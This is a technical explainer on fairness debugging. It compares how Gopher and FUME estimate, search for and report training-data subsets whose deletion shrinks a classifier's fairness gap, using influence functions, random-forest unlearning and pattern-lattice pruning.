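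The second-order estimates came closest to the results of retraining and were most accurate for subsets whose removal changed the parameters little. First-order and one-step estimates deviated more, especially for large subsets. This contradicts an earlier passage in the same paper, which describes the one-step method as more accurate than the second-order one.

Influence functions were up to 10,000 times faster than retraining when the subset contained up to 10% of the data. The one-step method took nearly as long as retraining, partly because its learning rate needs several rounds of adjustment and partly because Pradhan and colleagues sped up retraining by starting from the original parameters. They therefore reserve the one-step method for estimating the effect of editing rows instead of deleting them.

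A test of Gopher on larger datasets copied German Credit up to 1,600 times, producing 1.6 million rows, and estimated the effect of deleting 5% of them. Influence functions remained several orders of magnitude faster than retraining. Gopher computes the gradients and the Hessian once at the start, after which the time per subset is negligible. However, copying rows doesn't add attributes, so the test provides little evidence about models with many parameters. The number of entries in the Hessian is the square of the number of parameters, and inverting it soon becomes the main difficulty.

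The estimates are least reliable for neural networks. Those for Adult that fell far below the true effects came from the second-order formula, even though the network was tiny. Basu and colleagues had already found that neither first-order nor second-order estimates were good across different groups for deep networks. The derivation assumes that training reaches a minimum and that the Hessian is invertible, but a network's training may stop early, in which case $\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^*)$ isn't zero, and its Hessian may not be invertible. The loss can also have many minima, so even if the formula correctly described the nearest one, retraining from scratch could end up at another.

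### Newer estimates for groups

Two papers from 2026 try to improve group estimates in different ways. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, keep the simple first-order estimate of the parameter change but follow the measured quantity's response more closely. That quantity can be any smooth function of the parameters, including the probability gap. If $u_S = H^{-1}g_S$, their estimate is

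$$\Delta_{-S} - \Delta \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\Delta^{\top}u_S + \frac{1}{2n^2}\,u_S^{\top} H_\Delta\, u_S$$

where $H_\Delta$ contains the second derivatives of the gap. The second term can be split into contributions from pairs of rows. A pair contributes a lot when both rows push the parameters in directions that affect the gap in the same way.

Summing the influences of individual rows misses interactions between them, which are clearest when the measure is held-out loss. Two near-duplicate rows with the same label provide overlapping evidence, so removing one hardly raises the loss, but removing both does. These interactions are harder to predict for a fairness gap, because the gap is a difference between two averages and its curvature can be positive in some directions and negative in others.

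Heo and colleagues tested the method on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a ResNet-9 image classifier. They chose groups of similar examples because earlier estimates were known to fail on these. Each group consisted of a random training example and its nearest neighbours by predicted output, usually 400 examples in total. They retrained each model without each of 50 groups and compared the true changes in test loss with the estimates. Their method had the highest rank correlation in all six settings, improving on first-order influence by up to 0.67. The correction from Basu and colleagues was unstable, and adding it to the new estimate either made little difference or substantially reduced the correlation.

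This is a potential problem for Gopher, which relies on that correction. Pradhan and colleagues argue that second-order estimates are typically much better for coherent groups, whereas Heo and colleagues regard groups of similar examples as the hard case. The two claims may be compatible, because people who match "female and 45 or over" share two attributes but can differ in everything else, including their labels and predictions. Most of the models Heo and colleagues tested were also neural networks, for which the correction was already known to be unreliable. In the loan example, which uses logistic regression, the ranking of the methods is reversed. When six loans are deleted, the newer method's interaction term raises the estimate only from 21 points to 22.5, while the older correction reaches the true 30. Most of the newer method's error comes from the parameter change, which it does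 not correct.

The other paper starts from the fact that opposing effects can cancel in a sum. Suppose the lender deletes all ten older borrowers from the 20 loans. By the first-order estimate, deleting the six who repaid lowers the gap by 21 points, and deleting the four who defaulted raises it by 26. The sum is a rise of 5 points, which makes the group look unimportant, but retraining gives a rise of 10. Patterns defined by attributes such as age will often mix labels this way.

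*Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) measures how much individual influences vary within a group. In three settings, groups with more variation tended to have larger errors in their summed estimates. The paper then splits each group into two clusters with different effects and weights each cluster's contribution separately, using the curvature of the deleted rows to help choose the weights. For a logistic regression that distinguishes images of dogs and fish, with 30% of the training data removed, the median $R^2$ (1 means the estimates match the reference values perfectly) rose from 0.891 to 0.945. For ResNet-9, with 1% removed, it rose from 0.965 to 0.975. On MNIST, with 10% removed, rescaling the group's total gave 0.993, and using two clusters raised this to 0.995.

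These numbers measure agreement with the minimum of a modified objective, not with a retrained model. The objective removes the group but penalises departures from the original model's outputs and parameters. This avoids the problem of a retrained network ending up at a different minimum, but a developer who deletes data and trains again gets the retrained network. The removed groups were also random, not described by attributes, and neither 2026 paper tested a fairness gap. Still, the link between variation and error could help identify which of Gopher's estimates to verify by retraining. Gopher already computes the influence of every row, so measuring the spread within a pattern would take little extra computation.

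### Deleting rows from a random forest

None of these formulas applies to a random forest. Each tree in the forest sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether they own a home, and makes its prediction at the leaf where they end up. Deleting a row either leaves a question unchanged or replaces it with another, so there is no gradient or Hessian to compute. FUME instead uses machine unlearning, which aims to update a trained model as if certain rows had never been in the training data. Much of the research on unlearning responds to privacy laws that let people demand the deletion of their data.

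Surve and Pradhan use DaRE ("data removal-enabled") forests, which Brophy and Lowd (2020) introduced in *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests*. HedgeCut, an alternative, assumes that only a tiny fraction of the data will be deleted, so it is unsuitable for removing subsets of 5% to 15%.

DaRE stores counts at every node, the point where a tree splits the rows. An ordinary node uses the split that best separates favourable from unfavourable labels, for example by the Gini index, which is lower when the labels on each side are less mixed. The index depends only on how many rows go to each side and how many of those have a favourable label, so after a deletion, DaRE updates these counts and recalculates the index without going through the data again.

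In the 20 past loans, 7 of 11 homeowners and 2 of 9 renters repaid, so splitting on housing gives a Gini index of 0.410. Splitting on age gives 0.450, because 6 of 10 older and 3 of 10 younger borrowers repaid. The tree splits on housing because that index is lower. If the lender deletes one of the two younger homeowners who repaid, both splits score 0.416 and the tree can stay as it is. If the lender deletes the second as well, age scores 0.364 and housing 0.420, so the split has to change. DaRE then collects the remaining rows from lists stored in the leaves below that node and rebuilds only that part of the tree.

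Rebuilding takes the most computation near the top, where a node covers most of the data. DaRE therefore chooses the questions in the top layers at random, so that one needs replacing only if all the rows on one side of it are removed, which is rare. In the lower layers, DaRE still chooses the best question, but it reduces the computation by comparing only a random selection of thresholds for each numerical attribute. Between 5 and 25 thresholds were enough for accurate predictions. According to *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022), DaRE also differs from conventional forests by training each tree on all the data instead of a random sample. A random sample can contain the same row several times, which would complicate its deletion.

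Brophy and Lowd tested sequences of deletions on 13 real datasets and a synthetic one. DaRE was typically 100 to 10,000 times faster than retraining and lost less than 1% in predictive performance. The speedup should be smaller for FUME, because deleting a tenth of the data at once changes many more splits than deleting one row. In the worst case, when the first split of every tree changes, unlearning takes as long as retraining.

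The published running times give an idea of the cost. They cover the whole search for subsets:

| Dataset | Gopher | FUME |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 18 seconds | 131 seconds |
| Adult | 56 seconds | 688 seconds |
| SQF | 91 seconds | 5,268 seconds |

The two systems differ in their models, search rules and possibly hardware, so only part of the difference is due to unlearning. On ACS Income, FUME took almost two and a half hours. FUME could use a faster unlearning method in place of DaRE, because it only needs a procedure that returns the updated model. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *DynFrs*, report deletions orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods for tree-based models, with better predictive accuracy.

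### Why an exact method can differ from retraining

Surve and Pradhan stress that DaRE is exact, meaning that deleting rows produces the same model as retraining without them. But they also report that its estimates of a subset's effect on the gap were correct for subsets with up to 5% of the data and off by up to 25% for subsets with 5% to 15%. They don't explain why an exact method would produce these errors.

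The definition of "exact" resolves most of the contradiction. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the training algorithm and $\mathcal{R}$ the procedure that removes row $z$ from a trained model. Brophy and Lowd require that

$$P\big(\mathcal{A}(D \setminus z)\big) = P\big(\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{A}(D), D, z)\big)$$

Training a forest involves random choices, so the same data can produce many different forests. The equation requires each possible forest to be as likely under unlearning as under retraining, but a particular unlearned forest need not match a particular retrained one. Brophy and Lowd blur this by writing that unlearning yields "exactly the same model". Surve and Pradhan (2024), in *Example-Based Explanations for Random Forests Using Machine Unlearning*, correctly give the condition as the definition of exact unlearning for randomised algorithms. A similar passage in the FUME paper associates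 it with approximate unlearning instead.

Random variation could easily amount to 25% on German Credit, the dataset in this test. If 200 of its 1,000 people are held out, about 82 of those 200 belong to the protected group. Two changed predictions in that group would move its approval rate by 2.4 percentage points, about a quarter of the 10-point gap in the example.

Chance alone doesn't explain why small subsets did better. One possibility is that the researchers started retraining from the same random seed as the original forest. Deleting a few rows would then leave most of the random choices unchanged, while deleting 15% of the data would soon make them diverge. Another possibility is an error in the extension to subsets. Brophy and Lowd define exactness for deleting one row at a time, and Surve and Pradhan adapted the procedure to delete many together. They remark that, as subsets grow,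 the unlearned model's fairness stays close to that of the retrained model, "unlike accuracy". If unlearned forests are consistently less accurate than retrained ones, the adapted procedure isn't exact. Retraining several times with different seeds would show whether it is, because an exact method should differ from the retrained forests no more than they differ from each other.

The estimates nevertheless agreed well with retraining overall. Surve and Pradhan tested 1,000 random subsets and 1,000 subsets defined by shared attributes. For predictive parity and subsets with 5% to 15% of the data, most unlearning estimates matched or nearly matched the retraining results, and Surve and Pradhan report similar results for other sizes and fairness measures. This accuracy is enough to separate subsets with large effects from those with none, but not to rank subsets with similar effects. FUME's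 top five subsets for German Credit each contain 5% to 12% of the data and reduce the gap by 89.9% to 97.8%, so with errors of up to 25%, any of the five could have come first.

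## How are the candidate subsets searched?

Even a fast estimate is no help if there are too many subsets to try. A training set of 1,000 rows has $2^{1000}$ subsets, a number with 302 digits. Considering only patterns shrinks the space, but not by enough. If each of $p$ attributes has $d$ values, a pattern either leaves an attribute out or fixes it to one of its values, so there are

$$(d+1)^p - 1$$

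patterns. With 20 attributes and three values each, that makes about 1.1 trillion. At a millisecond per estimate, checking them all would take about 35 years. Gopher and FUME therefore build patterns step by step and abandon most of them early.

### Building patterns one condition at a time

Both systems base their search on frequent itemset mining, a technique for finding products that shoppers often buy together. Its best-known algorithm, Apriori (1994), starts with single products, combines the common ones into pairs, combines the common pairs into triples, and so on. Gopher and FUME combine conditions in the same way, forming a lattice of patterns with single conditions on the first level, pairs on the second and triples on the third.

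Gopher creates the first level by forming three conditions from every value of every attribute: equal to the value, below it and above it. For numerical attributes, the developer can group the values into bins first, which avoids near-identical conditions such as "hours < 40" and "hours < 42". To reach the next level, Gopher merges two patterns that differ in only one condition. For example, "under 45, woman" and "under 45, renter" merge into "under 45, woman, renter". The two shorter patterns are the parents of the longer one.

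Take a lattice with four conditions: "under 45", "45 or over", "woman" and "renter". They have 15 possible combinations. Suppose the minimum support is 5% and the estimates are as follows:

| Pattern | Support | Responsibility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 60% | 0.05 | keep |
| 45 or over | 40% | 0.20 | keep |
| Woman | 30% | 0.10 | keep |
| Renter | 25% | 0.15 | keep |
| Under 45, woman | 18% | 0.22 | keep |
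| Under 45, renter | 21% | 0.25 | keep |
| 45 or over, woman | 12% | 0.16 | drop: weaker than "45 or over" |
| Woman, renter | 10% | 0.12 | drop: weaker than "renter" |
| 45 or over, renter | 4% | no estimate | drop: too small |
| Under 45, 45 or over | 0% | no estimate | drop: contradiction |
| Under 45, woman, renter | 8% | 0.40 | keep |

Gopher keeps all four single conditions because each has enough support. On the second level, it drops the contradictory pair and the pair with too little support without estimating their responsibility. It keeps a remaining pair only if its responsibility is higher than that of both parents. The two surviving pairs share the condition "under 45", so they merge into the only triple. The search ends there, after nine estimates, because there is no other triple to merge it with. The triple has the highest interestingness, 0.40/0.08 = 5.

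The search keeps the triple even though it drops "woman, renter", one of the triple's three pairs, because any two of those pairs are enough to produce the triple.

FUME follows the same scheme with three additions. It stops at a maximum number of conditions, because Surve and Pradhan consider long patterns hard to interpret. It doesn't extend a pattern whose removal fails to reduce the gap. It also leaves patterns above an upper support limit off the final list, but still merges them with others because the result may be small enough. With a support range of 5% to 15%, the triple would be the only pattern from the table on FUME's list. The published pseudocode skips the estimate for patterns above the upper limit, so it's unclear how FUME compares these patterns with their extensions.

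### Which pruning rules can lose a good pattern?

The search can drop any pattern below the minimum support, along with every pattern built from it, without losing any that would have qualified. Every row that matches "45 or over, renter, woman" also matches "45 or over, renter", so adding a condition cannot raise the support. If a pattern covers less than 5% of the data, so does every pattern built from it. Contradictory patterns can be dropped for the same reason, since they match no rows. A length limit excludes only patterns that the user has chosen not to see.

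The requirement that a longer pattern outperform both its parents is only a heuristic, and it is hard to meet. The longer pattern covers only some of each parent's rows, so it has to remove more of the gap by deleting fewer rows. This can happen when the parent's other rows reduce the gap.

In Gopher, the requirement also conflicts with the ranking. Pradhan and colleagues point out that a pattern with more responsibility than its parents must also have more interestingness, because its support is no larger, but the reverse doesn't hold. Suppose a parent has 30% of the data and a responsibility of 0.60, and a longer pattern has 6% and 0.55. Their interestingness scores are 2 and 9.2, so the longer pattern is a far better explanation by Gopher's own measure, but Gopher drops it. One worked example in the paper compares interestingness instead, which would keep the longer pattern, but the pseudocode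 and the stated rule compare responsibility.

On the Adult data, deleting all married people removes almost the whole gap, and the parent rule would keep an extension of "married" only if deleting the people it matches removed even more. With accurate estimates, the rule would therefore discard almost every pattern that isolates a smaller, more suspicious group among the married.

A strong pattern can also disappear without Gopher ever estimating its effect. Take the earlier logistic regression with one parameter, where 13 of the 20 past loans fit the rule that older borrowers repay and younger ones default, and seven contradict it. After retraining, the gap in predicted repayment probability is the number of fitting loans minus the number of contradicting ones, divided by the total. It starts at (13 − 7)/20, or 30 points. Suppose the lender also knows each borrower's sex and marital status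 and the purpose of each loan:

| Deleted pattern | Fitting loans deleted | Contradicting loans deleted | New gap | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 8 | 4 | 25.0 points | 0.17 |
| Unmarried | 8 | 4 | 25.0 points | 0.17 |
| Car loan | 5 | 4 | 45.5 points | −0.52 |
| Woman, unmarried | 4 | 2 | 28.6 points | 0.05 |
| Woman, car loan | 4 | 2 | 28.6 points | 0.05 |
| Unmarried, car loan | 4 | 2 | 28.6 points | 0.05 |
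| Woman, unmarried, car loan | 4 | 0 | 12.5 points | 0.58 |

Deleting the four car loans to unmarried women removes more than half of the gap. But each pair of these three conditions is weaker than "woman" or "unmarried" alone, so Gopher drops all three pairs and never forms the triple. FUME would miss the triple too. The best remaining pattern has a responsibility of 0.17 and contains 60% of the data.

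Pradhan and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that longer patterns are harder to interpret, so an extra condition should be kept only if it removes more of the gap. Surve and Pradhan instead argue that FUME needs a heuristic because fairness measures are not additive over rows, which rules out Apriori's safe pruning. But the search would miss the triple even with an additive measure. Under the first-order estimate, which is additive, deleting a fitting loan lowers the gap by 3.5 points and deleting a contradicting one raises it by 6.5. The estimated reduction is then 2 points for "woman", 1 point for each pair and 14 for the triple, so the search would still discard the pairs before reaching the triple. Apriori's pruning is safe because every row adds to support, whereas a row can either widen or narrow the gap.

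For first-order estimates, a safe alternative is to count only the rows whose deletion lowers the gap. In "woman, unmarried", these are the four fitting loans, which together lower the gap by an estimated 14 points when deleted. Adding conditions to the pair cannot raise that total, so no extension can lower the gap by more than 14 points. Since 14 is well above the best result so far, the search should continue. Neither system uses such a bound, and it would not hold for Gopher's second-order estimates or for the models that FUME obtains by unlearning.

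Estimation errors can also determine whether a pattern passes. On the medical survey data, FUME kept "cancer diagnosis, no chronic bronchitis" because it reduced the gap by 80.8%, compared with 71.5% for "cancer diagnosis" alone. The two groups differ by only 0.31% of the data. Since estimates for subsets of this size can be off by up to 25%, the longer pattern's advantage could be noise.

### What the search costs

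Pradhan and colleagues timed Gopher on German Credit while allowing longer and longer patterns:

| Maximum number of conditions | Candidates | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 371 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 2,770 | 1.59 |
| 4 | 13,625 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 36,704 | 269 |
| 6 | 62,955 | 1,472 |

Going from five conditions to six multiplies the number of candidates by 1.7 but the time by 5.5. This is probably because Gopher's pseudocode compares every pattern on a level with every other to see which can merge. For 36,704 patterns, that is about 670 million comparisons. Removing overlapping patterns from the final list never took more than a tenth of a second.

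The parent rule also seems to have excluded few patterns in this test. The 29 single conditions can form at most 406 pairs and 3,654 triples, and Gopher considered most of them. Either the rule was switched off or a surprising number of patterns beat both parents.

FUME's pruning looks far more effective, although the total reported for triples exaggerates it. On German Credit, Surve and Pradhan report that FUME explored 59 of 69 single conditions, 1,322 of 2,346 pairs, 502 of 873,181 triples and 416 of 125,751 patterns with four conditions. The total of 873,181 is the number of ways to choose two of the 1,322 pairs, but two pairs can merge into a triple only if they share a condition, and most don't. The 69 conditions can form at most 52,394 different triples, so FUME explored about 1% of them, not 0.06%.

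FUME's total running time ranged from 131 seconds on German Credit to 8,615 on ACS Income, and it seems to depend more on the number of attributes than on the number of rows. FUME took 2,388 seconds on the medical survey data, which have 42 attributes, and 688 seconds on Adult, which has 10 attributes but about four times as many rows. In tests on synthetic data, increasing the number of values per attribute had no clear effect. More values create more conditions, but each condition covers fewer rows, so FUME discards many of them for falling below the minimum support.

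Gopher's search times don't include its preparation. For the neural network on Adult, computing the gradients and the Hessian took about 1,800 seconds before the 56-second search. The total of 1,856 seconds exceeds FUME's 688, although the two systems were explaining different models. Retraining the network without one subset took more than 10 seconds, so Gopher saves time only if the developer wants to compare more than about 185 subsets.

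### Searching with a tree or a random walk

Pradhan and colleagues compare Gopher's lattice with a simpler search called FO-tree. FO-tree computes the first-order influence of every training row on the gap, then trains a decision tree to predict these influences from the rows' attributes. Each split uses the condition that best separates rows with high influence from rows with low influence. The conditions on the path from the top of the tree to any node form a pattern, and FO-tree returns the nodes whose rows have the largest combined influence.

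The influences of all training rows add up to zero because their gradients add up to zero at the minimum. In the loan example, the 13 fitting loans contribute 13 × 3.5 = 45.5 points and the seven contradicting ones contribute 7 × (−6.5) = −45.5. So for any first split, deleting one branch appears to narrow the gap by exactly as much as deleting the other would widen it.

FO-tree doesn't require a pattern to score higher than its parents, so it can find patterns that the lattice search misses. On the 20 loans, it splits first on car loans and then on sex and marital status, which isolates the car loans to unmarried women. No other node has a higher combined influence.

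The drawback is that each split limits everything below it. A tree with three levels of splits contains only 14 patterns, all of which include the first condition or its opposite, so a small change at the top can replace the whole list. On German Credit, Pradhan and colleagues trained the classifier with two software libraries, PyTorch and scikit-learn, and got entirely different trees, one splitting first on age and the other on the instalment rate. FO-tree also adds up individual influences, which leads to errors for large groups.

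A random search avoids committing to one first condition. *Stress-Testing Causal Claims via Cardinality Repairs* (Gabbay, Guan and colleagues, 2025) presents SubCure, a system for a related problem. It looks for a small group whose removal moves an average treatment effect into a chosen range. This effect is the difference in average outcome that a treatment causes, such as the effect of home ownership on a credit rating.

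Each random walk in SubCure starts from a pattern with many conditions that matches a few actual rows, then removes one condition at a time so the group grows. SubCure favours removals that have previously moved the effect in the right direction, and abandons a walk when the group becomes too large. It returns the first group that reaches the target range, which need not be the smallest. On German Credit, with up to 1,000 walks per run, it found no group below 20% of the data that brought the effect close enough to zero, but a random search can't rule one out.

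### How hard is it to find the best subset?

None of these methods guarantees the best answer, and some versions of the problem may have no efficient exact solution. Gabbay and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of rows whose removal moves an average treatment effect into a target range is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

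The proof turns subset sum, a problem known to be hard, into a deletion problem. An example of subset sum is deciding whether some of the numbers 1, 3 and 5 add up to 4. Gabbay and colleagues create a treated row for each number, with that number as its outcome, and one more treated row with outcome −4. All untreated rows have outcome 0. The treatment effect is exactly zero only if the remaining treated outcomes add up to zero, so deleting the row with 5 and keeping those with 1, 3 and −4 gives the solution, 1 + 3 = 4.

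This argument needs outcomes of any size and a target that the effect must hit exactly. Labels in a fairness problem are only favourable or unfavourable, so with two groups, the statistical parity gap in the labels depends on just four counts, the favourable and unfavourable labels in each group. A developer can find the smallest deletion in polynomial time by trying different counts instead of different sets of rows. Duong and Conrad call the search for the least discriminatory subset NP-hard if the measure is a black box, and therefore use genetic algorithms. Statistical parity between two groups isn't a black box, so the search is easy in that case.

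The counts alone don't determine a retrained classifier's predictions, which also depend on the other attributes of the deleted rows. This makes the problem look much harder, but the subset-sum proof doesn't cover this case.

Gabbay and colleagues also prove that choosing which pattern to delete is NP-complete for treatment effects. They add a new attribute for every row, with the value 1 for that row and 0 for all others. In a table with four rows, the pattern "new attribute 1 is 0 and new attribute 4 is 0" selects exactly rows 2 and 3. Every set of rows now has a pattern that selects it, so finding the best pattern is at least as hard as finding the best set of rows. This step works for any measure, including a fairness gap, as long as the classifier doesn't use the new attributes. A proof that finding the best set of rows is hard for fairness gaps would therefore also show that pattern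 search is hard for them.

The construction also relies on having as many attributes as rows and on patterns of almost any length. If pattern length is capped, the number of patterns grows only polynomially with the number of conditions. FUME's 69 conditions on German Credit form at most 54,809 patterns of up to three conditions, fewer than the 62,955 candidates that Gopher handled in under 25 minutes. On a dataset of this size, a developer could drop the parent rule and estimate the effect of every short pattern with enough support.

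### Greedy selection and an exact method

The simplest way to select individual rows is a greedy method that scores each row by the effect of deleting it alone and takes the $k$ rows with the highest scores. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu et al., 2024) proves that this method can fail even for linear regression with perfectly accurate scores.

One cause is amplification, where deleting similar rows together has a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Let $h$ be a row's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the row pulls the fitted line towards itself. If the data contain $c$ identical copies of the row, deleting all of them has

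$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of deleting one. For two copies with a leverage of 0.3, the factor is 3.5 instead of 2. The opposite problem is cancellation, where two rows each have a large effect alone but deleting both has less effect than deleting just one.

An adaptive version deletes the best row, refits the model and scores the remaining rows again. Hu and colleagues prove that this finds the best pair in their cancellation example if the strongest single row belongs to that pair. Otherwise the first deletion is wrong, and the algorithm can't undo it. In experiments with linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network, the adaptive version beat the simple one for every subset size tested. However, greedy selection isn't guaranteed to come close to the optimum. The standard guarantee requires each additional row to contribute less as the set grows, but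 amplification makes additional rows contribute more.

The failure proofs concern a linear regression's prediction for one test case. The gap between two groups' average predicted scores is also a linear function of the model's parameters, so the same formulas apply to it when the model is a linear regression. The proofs don't cover other classifiers, but greedy selection can fail there too, as in the first loan example, where deleting the two younger homeowners has an effect only if the lender deletes both.

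For one narrow problem, an exact and fast solution exists. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, consider a regression with a single coefficient $\beta$. If row $i$ has input $x_i$ and residual $r_i$ (its outcome minus the fitted value), deleting a set $S$ lowers the coefficient by

$$\beta - \beta_{-S} = \frac{\sum_{i\in S} w_i}{T - \sum_{i\in S} c_i}, \qquad w_i = x_i r_i,\quad c_i = x_i^2$$

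where $T$ is the sum of all $c_i$. The algorithm starts with a guess $\eta$ for the largest possible value of this ratio, gives each row the score $w_i + \eta c_i$, and selects the $k$ rows with the highest scores. The ratio for these rows becomes the new guess, and the process repeats until the selection stops changing.

Suppose four rows A, B, C and D have $w$ values of 6, 4, 4 and −14 and $c$ values of 1, 4, 4 and 3, and we want to delete two. Row A has the largest effect alone, 6/11 = 0.55, so a greedy search takes it first and then adds B or C, for an effect of 10/7 = 1.43. The exact algorithm starts with $\eta = 0$ and selects the same two rows. It then sets $\eta = 1.43$, which gives A a score of 7.4 and B and C scores of 9.7 each, so it switches to B and C. Their effect is 8/4 = 2, and the next round selects them again.

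Konrad and Kuschnig prove that this method always finds the best set. It matched an exhaustive search in every simulation small enough to check. It took less than 0.2 seconds to choose 100,000 deletions from a million rows, whereas trying every way to delete ten rows out of 100 would take about 200 days at a microsecond per set.

A classifier's gap usually depends on many parameters, often nonlinearly, so the ratio formula doesn't apply. The algorithm also must be able to select any $k$ rows. Konrad and Kuschnig suggest constraining this selection to find clusters or other structured sets, but leave this to future work. A search for patterns would need such a constraint, because the highest-scoring rows will rarely be exactly the ones that match a short description.

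## Which subsets have been found, and how much of the gap do they account for?

Pradhan and colleagues ran Gopher on German Credit, Adult and the stop-question-frisk data (SQF). Surve and Pradhan ran FUME on the same three datasets, on ACS Income and on the medical survey data (MEPS). Both papers describe the published reductions as the change in the gap after retraining without the subset. These are the leading patterns for statistical parity:

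| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | System and model | Leading pattern | Support | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | age | Gopher, logistic regression | Women aged 45 or over | 5.00% | 55.2% |
| German Credit | age | FUME, random forest | Checking account below 0 DM, many dependants | 5.00% | 97.79% |
| Adult | sex | Gopher, neural network | Men with a bachelor's degree in the private sector | 7.89% | 12.00% |
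| Adult | sex | FUME, random forest | Men with a bachelor's degree | 11.67% | 51.89% |
| SQF | race | Gopher, logistic regression | Black people under 25, stopped outside, not fitting a relevant description | 16.89% | 25.6% |
| SQF | race | FUME, random forest | Women | 6.51% | 100% |
| ACS Income | sex | FUME, random forest | Private-sector employees who work overtime | 14.74% | 27.32% |
| MEPS | race | FUME, random forest | Cancer diagnosis, no chronic bronchitis | 5.86% | 80.75% |

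FUME's percentage reductions are much larger than Gopher's, but the two methods were tested on models with different gaps. Zhu and colleagues show a gap of 19.6 percentage points for Gopher's logistic regression on German Credit, while Surve and Pradhan describe a gap of about 10 points for their random forest. If the main experiments started from these gaps, deleting the older women removed 10.8 points and deleting FUME's top subset removed 9.8.

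### German Credit

Gopher found two other patterns on German Credit. The first, men aged 45 or over who had duly repaid all their credits, covers 6.25% of the data and accounts for 35.8% of the gap. The second covers 5.13% of the data and accounts for 14.8% of the gap. It has four conditions, none of them about age: no co-debtor, one to four years in a job, an instalment rate of 4% and two years at an address. Pradhan and colleagues found that this group was mostly older people with good credit labels, so removing it weakens the association between age and good credit in the training data.

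None of FUME's five patterns mentions age:

| Pattern | Support | Reduction in the gap | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking account below 0 DM, many dependants | 5.00% | 97.79% | 3.42% |
| Savings of 100 to 500 DM, skilled employee | 7.13% | 95.58% | 1.37% |
| Instalment plan at a bank, no co-debtor | 12.00% | 93.38% | 0.68% |
| No checking account, no known property | 5.25% | 91.17% | 0% |
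| Renter, female and divorced, separated or married | 10.00% | 89.91% | 2.74% |

The accuracy figures come from Surve and Pradhan's earlier paper on FairDebugger, FUME's forerunner, and that paper lists the same five subsets. The figures are consistent with a test set of 200 people, of whom the original forest classified 146 correctly. If so, the accuracy losses amount to between zero and five additional errors.

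These reductions can add up to more than 100% of the gap, so they are not shares of a fixed total. The top pattern includes only people whose checking account is below zero, and another includes only people with no checking account, so the two subsets have no rows in common. Deleting the first closes 97.79% of the gap and deleting the second closes 91.17%, a total of about 189%. Either deletion alone nearly equalises the forest's treatment of the two age groups, so neither subset can be the sole source of the disparity.

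Results for the same dataset also differ between papers from the same research group. Zhu and colleagues name women under 45 as an influential group for the logistic regression, whereas Pradhan and colleagues name women aged 45 or over. Zhu and colleagues changed the younger women to older men in the training data, which cut the gap by 42%, from 19.6 to 11.4 points. Pradhan and colleagues changed the older women to younger men and also report a 42% cut, so the two papers may be describing the same result with the age groups reversed.

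The discrepancy is larger for the random forest. In a 2023 poster, *Fairness Debugging of Tree-based Models using Machine Unlearning*, Surve and Pradhan searched German Credit for subsets that explain a gap in predictive parity. Deleting renters (18.12% of the data) closed 88.87% of the gap, and deleting foreign workers with a bank instalment plan (13.75%) closed 76.19%. Their 2024 paper on FairDebugger uses the same dataset, type of forest and fairness measure, but its best subset closes only 25.28%. The foreign-worker subset falls within that paper's support range of 5% to 15%, so it would have ranked first by a wide margin if its effect had been the same as in the poster. Neither publication explains the change. Differences in the training and test split, the bins for numerical attributes or the random seed could each have contributed.

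### Adult

On Adult, the two systems find similar top groups. FUME's is men with a bachelor's degree, and Gopher's is the men in that group who work in the private sector. Gopher's other patterns are divorced or separated women aged 45 or over (6.27%, 11.01%) and women with some college education who are not listed as a wife or husband (7.39%, 6.02%).

Pradhan and colleagues trace the bias to the household incomes recorded for married people. More of the married people in the data are men, so being male is associated with high income. This explanation fits their observation that deleting all married people removes almost the whole gap. It's less clear how it applies to the three listed patterns, none of which selects married people. Those patterns also don't include the paper's opening example, husbands in federal jobs.

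In an experiment on editing rows, the same paper lists other top patterns for Adult: people aged 45 or over who are divorced, separated or widowed (9.1%, 13.3%), never-married women (14.3%, 19.1%) and wives with a bachelor's degree (7.6%, 9.1%). These patterns probably explain a logistic regression instead of the neural network, because logistic regression is the paper's default model. If so, changing the model was enough to replace all three patterns.

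The last group, wives with a bachelor's degree, has a support of 7.6%, but all women with a bachelor's degree make up only 5.04% of the data in Surve and Pradhan's version of Adult. The two research teams must have prepared the data differently, which is another reason their lists may not match.

Two of the five subsets FUME found on Adult raised the forest's accuracy when deleted, the men with a bachelor's degree by 1.47% and the middle-aged sales workers by 1.04%. Deleting any of the other three lowered accuracy by 1% to 2.5%.

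### Stop-question-frisk

Gopher's top two patterns on SQF cover Black people whom the police stopped outside and who did not fit a relevant description. The first covers those under 25, and the second those aged 25 to 45 (12.95%, 13.7%). The last pattern covers white people who seemed to be "casing" (studying) a potential victim but were neither near the scene of an offence nor engaged in a violent crime (7.04%, 8.16%).

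Pradhan and colleagues interpret these groups as Black people who were frisked and white people who weren't. A model learns from such rows to associate being white with "not frisked". They call the treatment of the white suspects a clear case of discrimination. But the patterns don't include the label, so each group can contain both frisked and unfrisked people. The paper doesn't report the proportions.

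FUME's top subset is all women, with no condition on race. The other four involve build, weight and the grounds for the stop, and removing any one of them closes between 31% and 40% of the gap. The largest reduction among these four, 39.95%, comes from removing people of light weight who weren't casing a victim, who make up 6.44% of the training data. Surve and Pradhan say that sex is highly correlated with race in the subset of women, so removing the women breaks the model's dependence on sex and thereby on race. But sex can't be correlated with anything within a subset where everyone has the same sex, so they may have meant the dataset as a whole.

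### The two larger surveys

On ACS Income, removing FUME's best subset closes 27.32% of the gap. The next four subsets, with their share of the data followed by the share of the gap their removal closes, are seniors (10.41%, 20.30%), middle-aged people with some college credits but no degree (9.59%, 15.01%), part-time workers (14.31%, 14.21%) and local government employees (8.58%, 12.30%). Part-time workers account for slightly less of the gap than of the data. When Surve and Pradhan allowed subsets with more than 30% of the data, they found some whose removal reduced the gap by around 70%.

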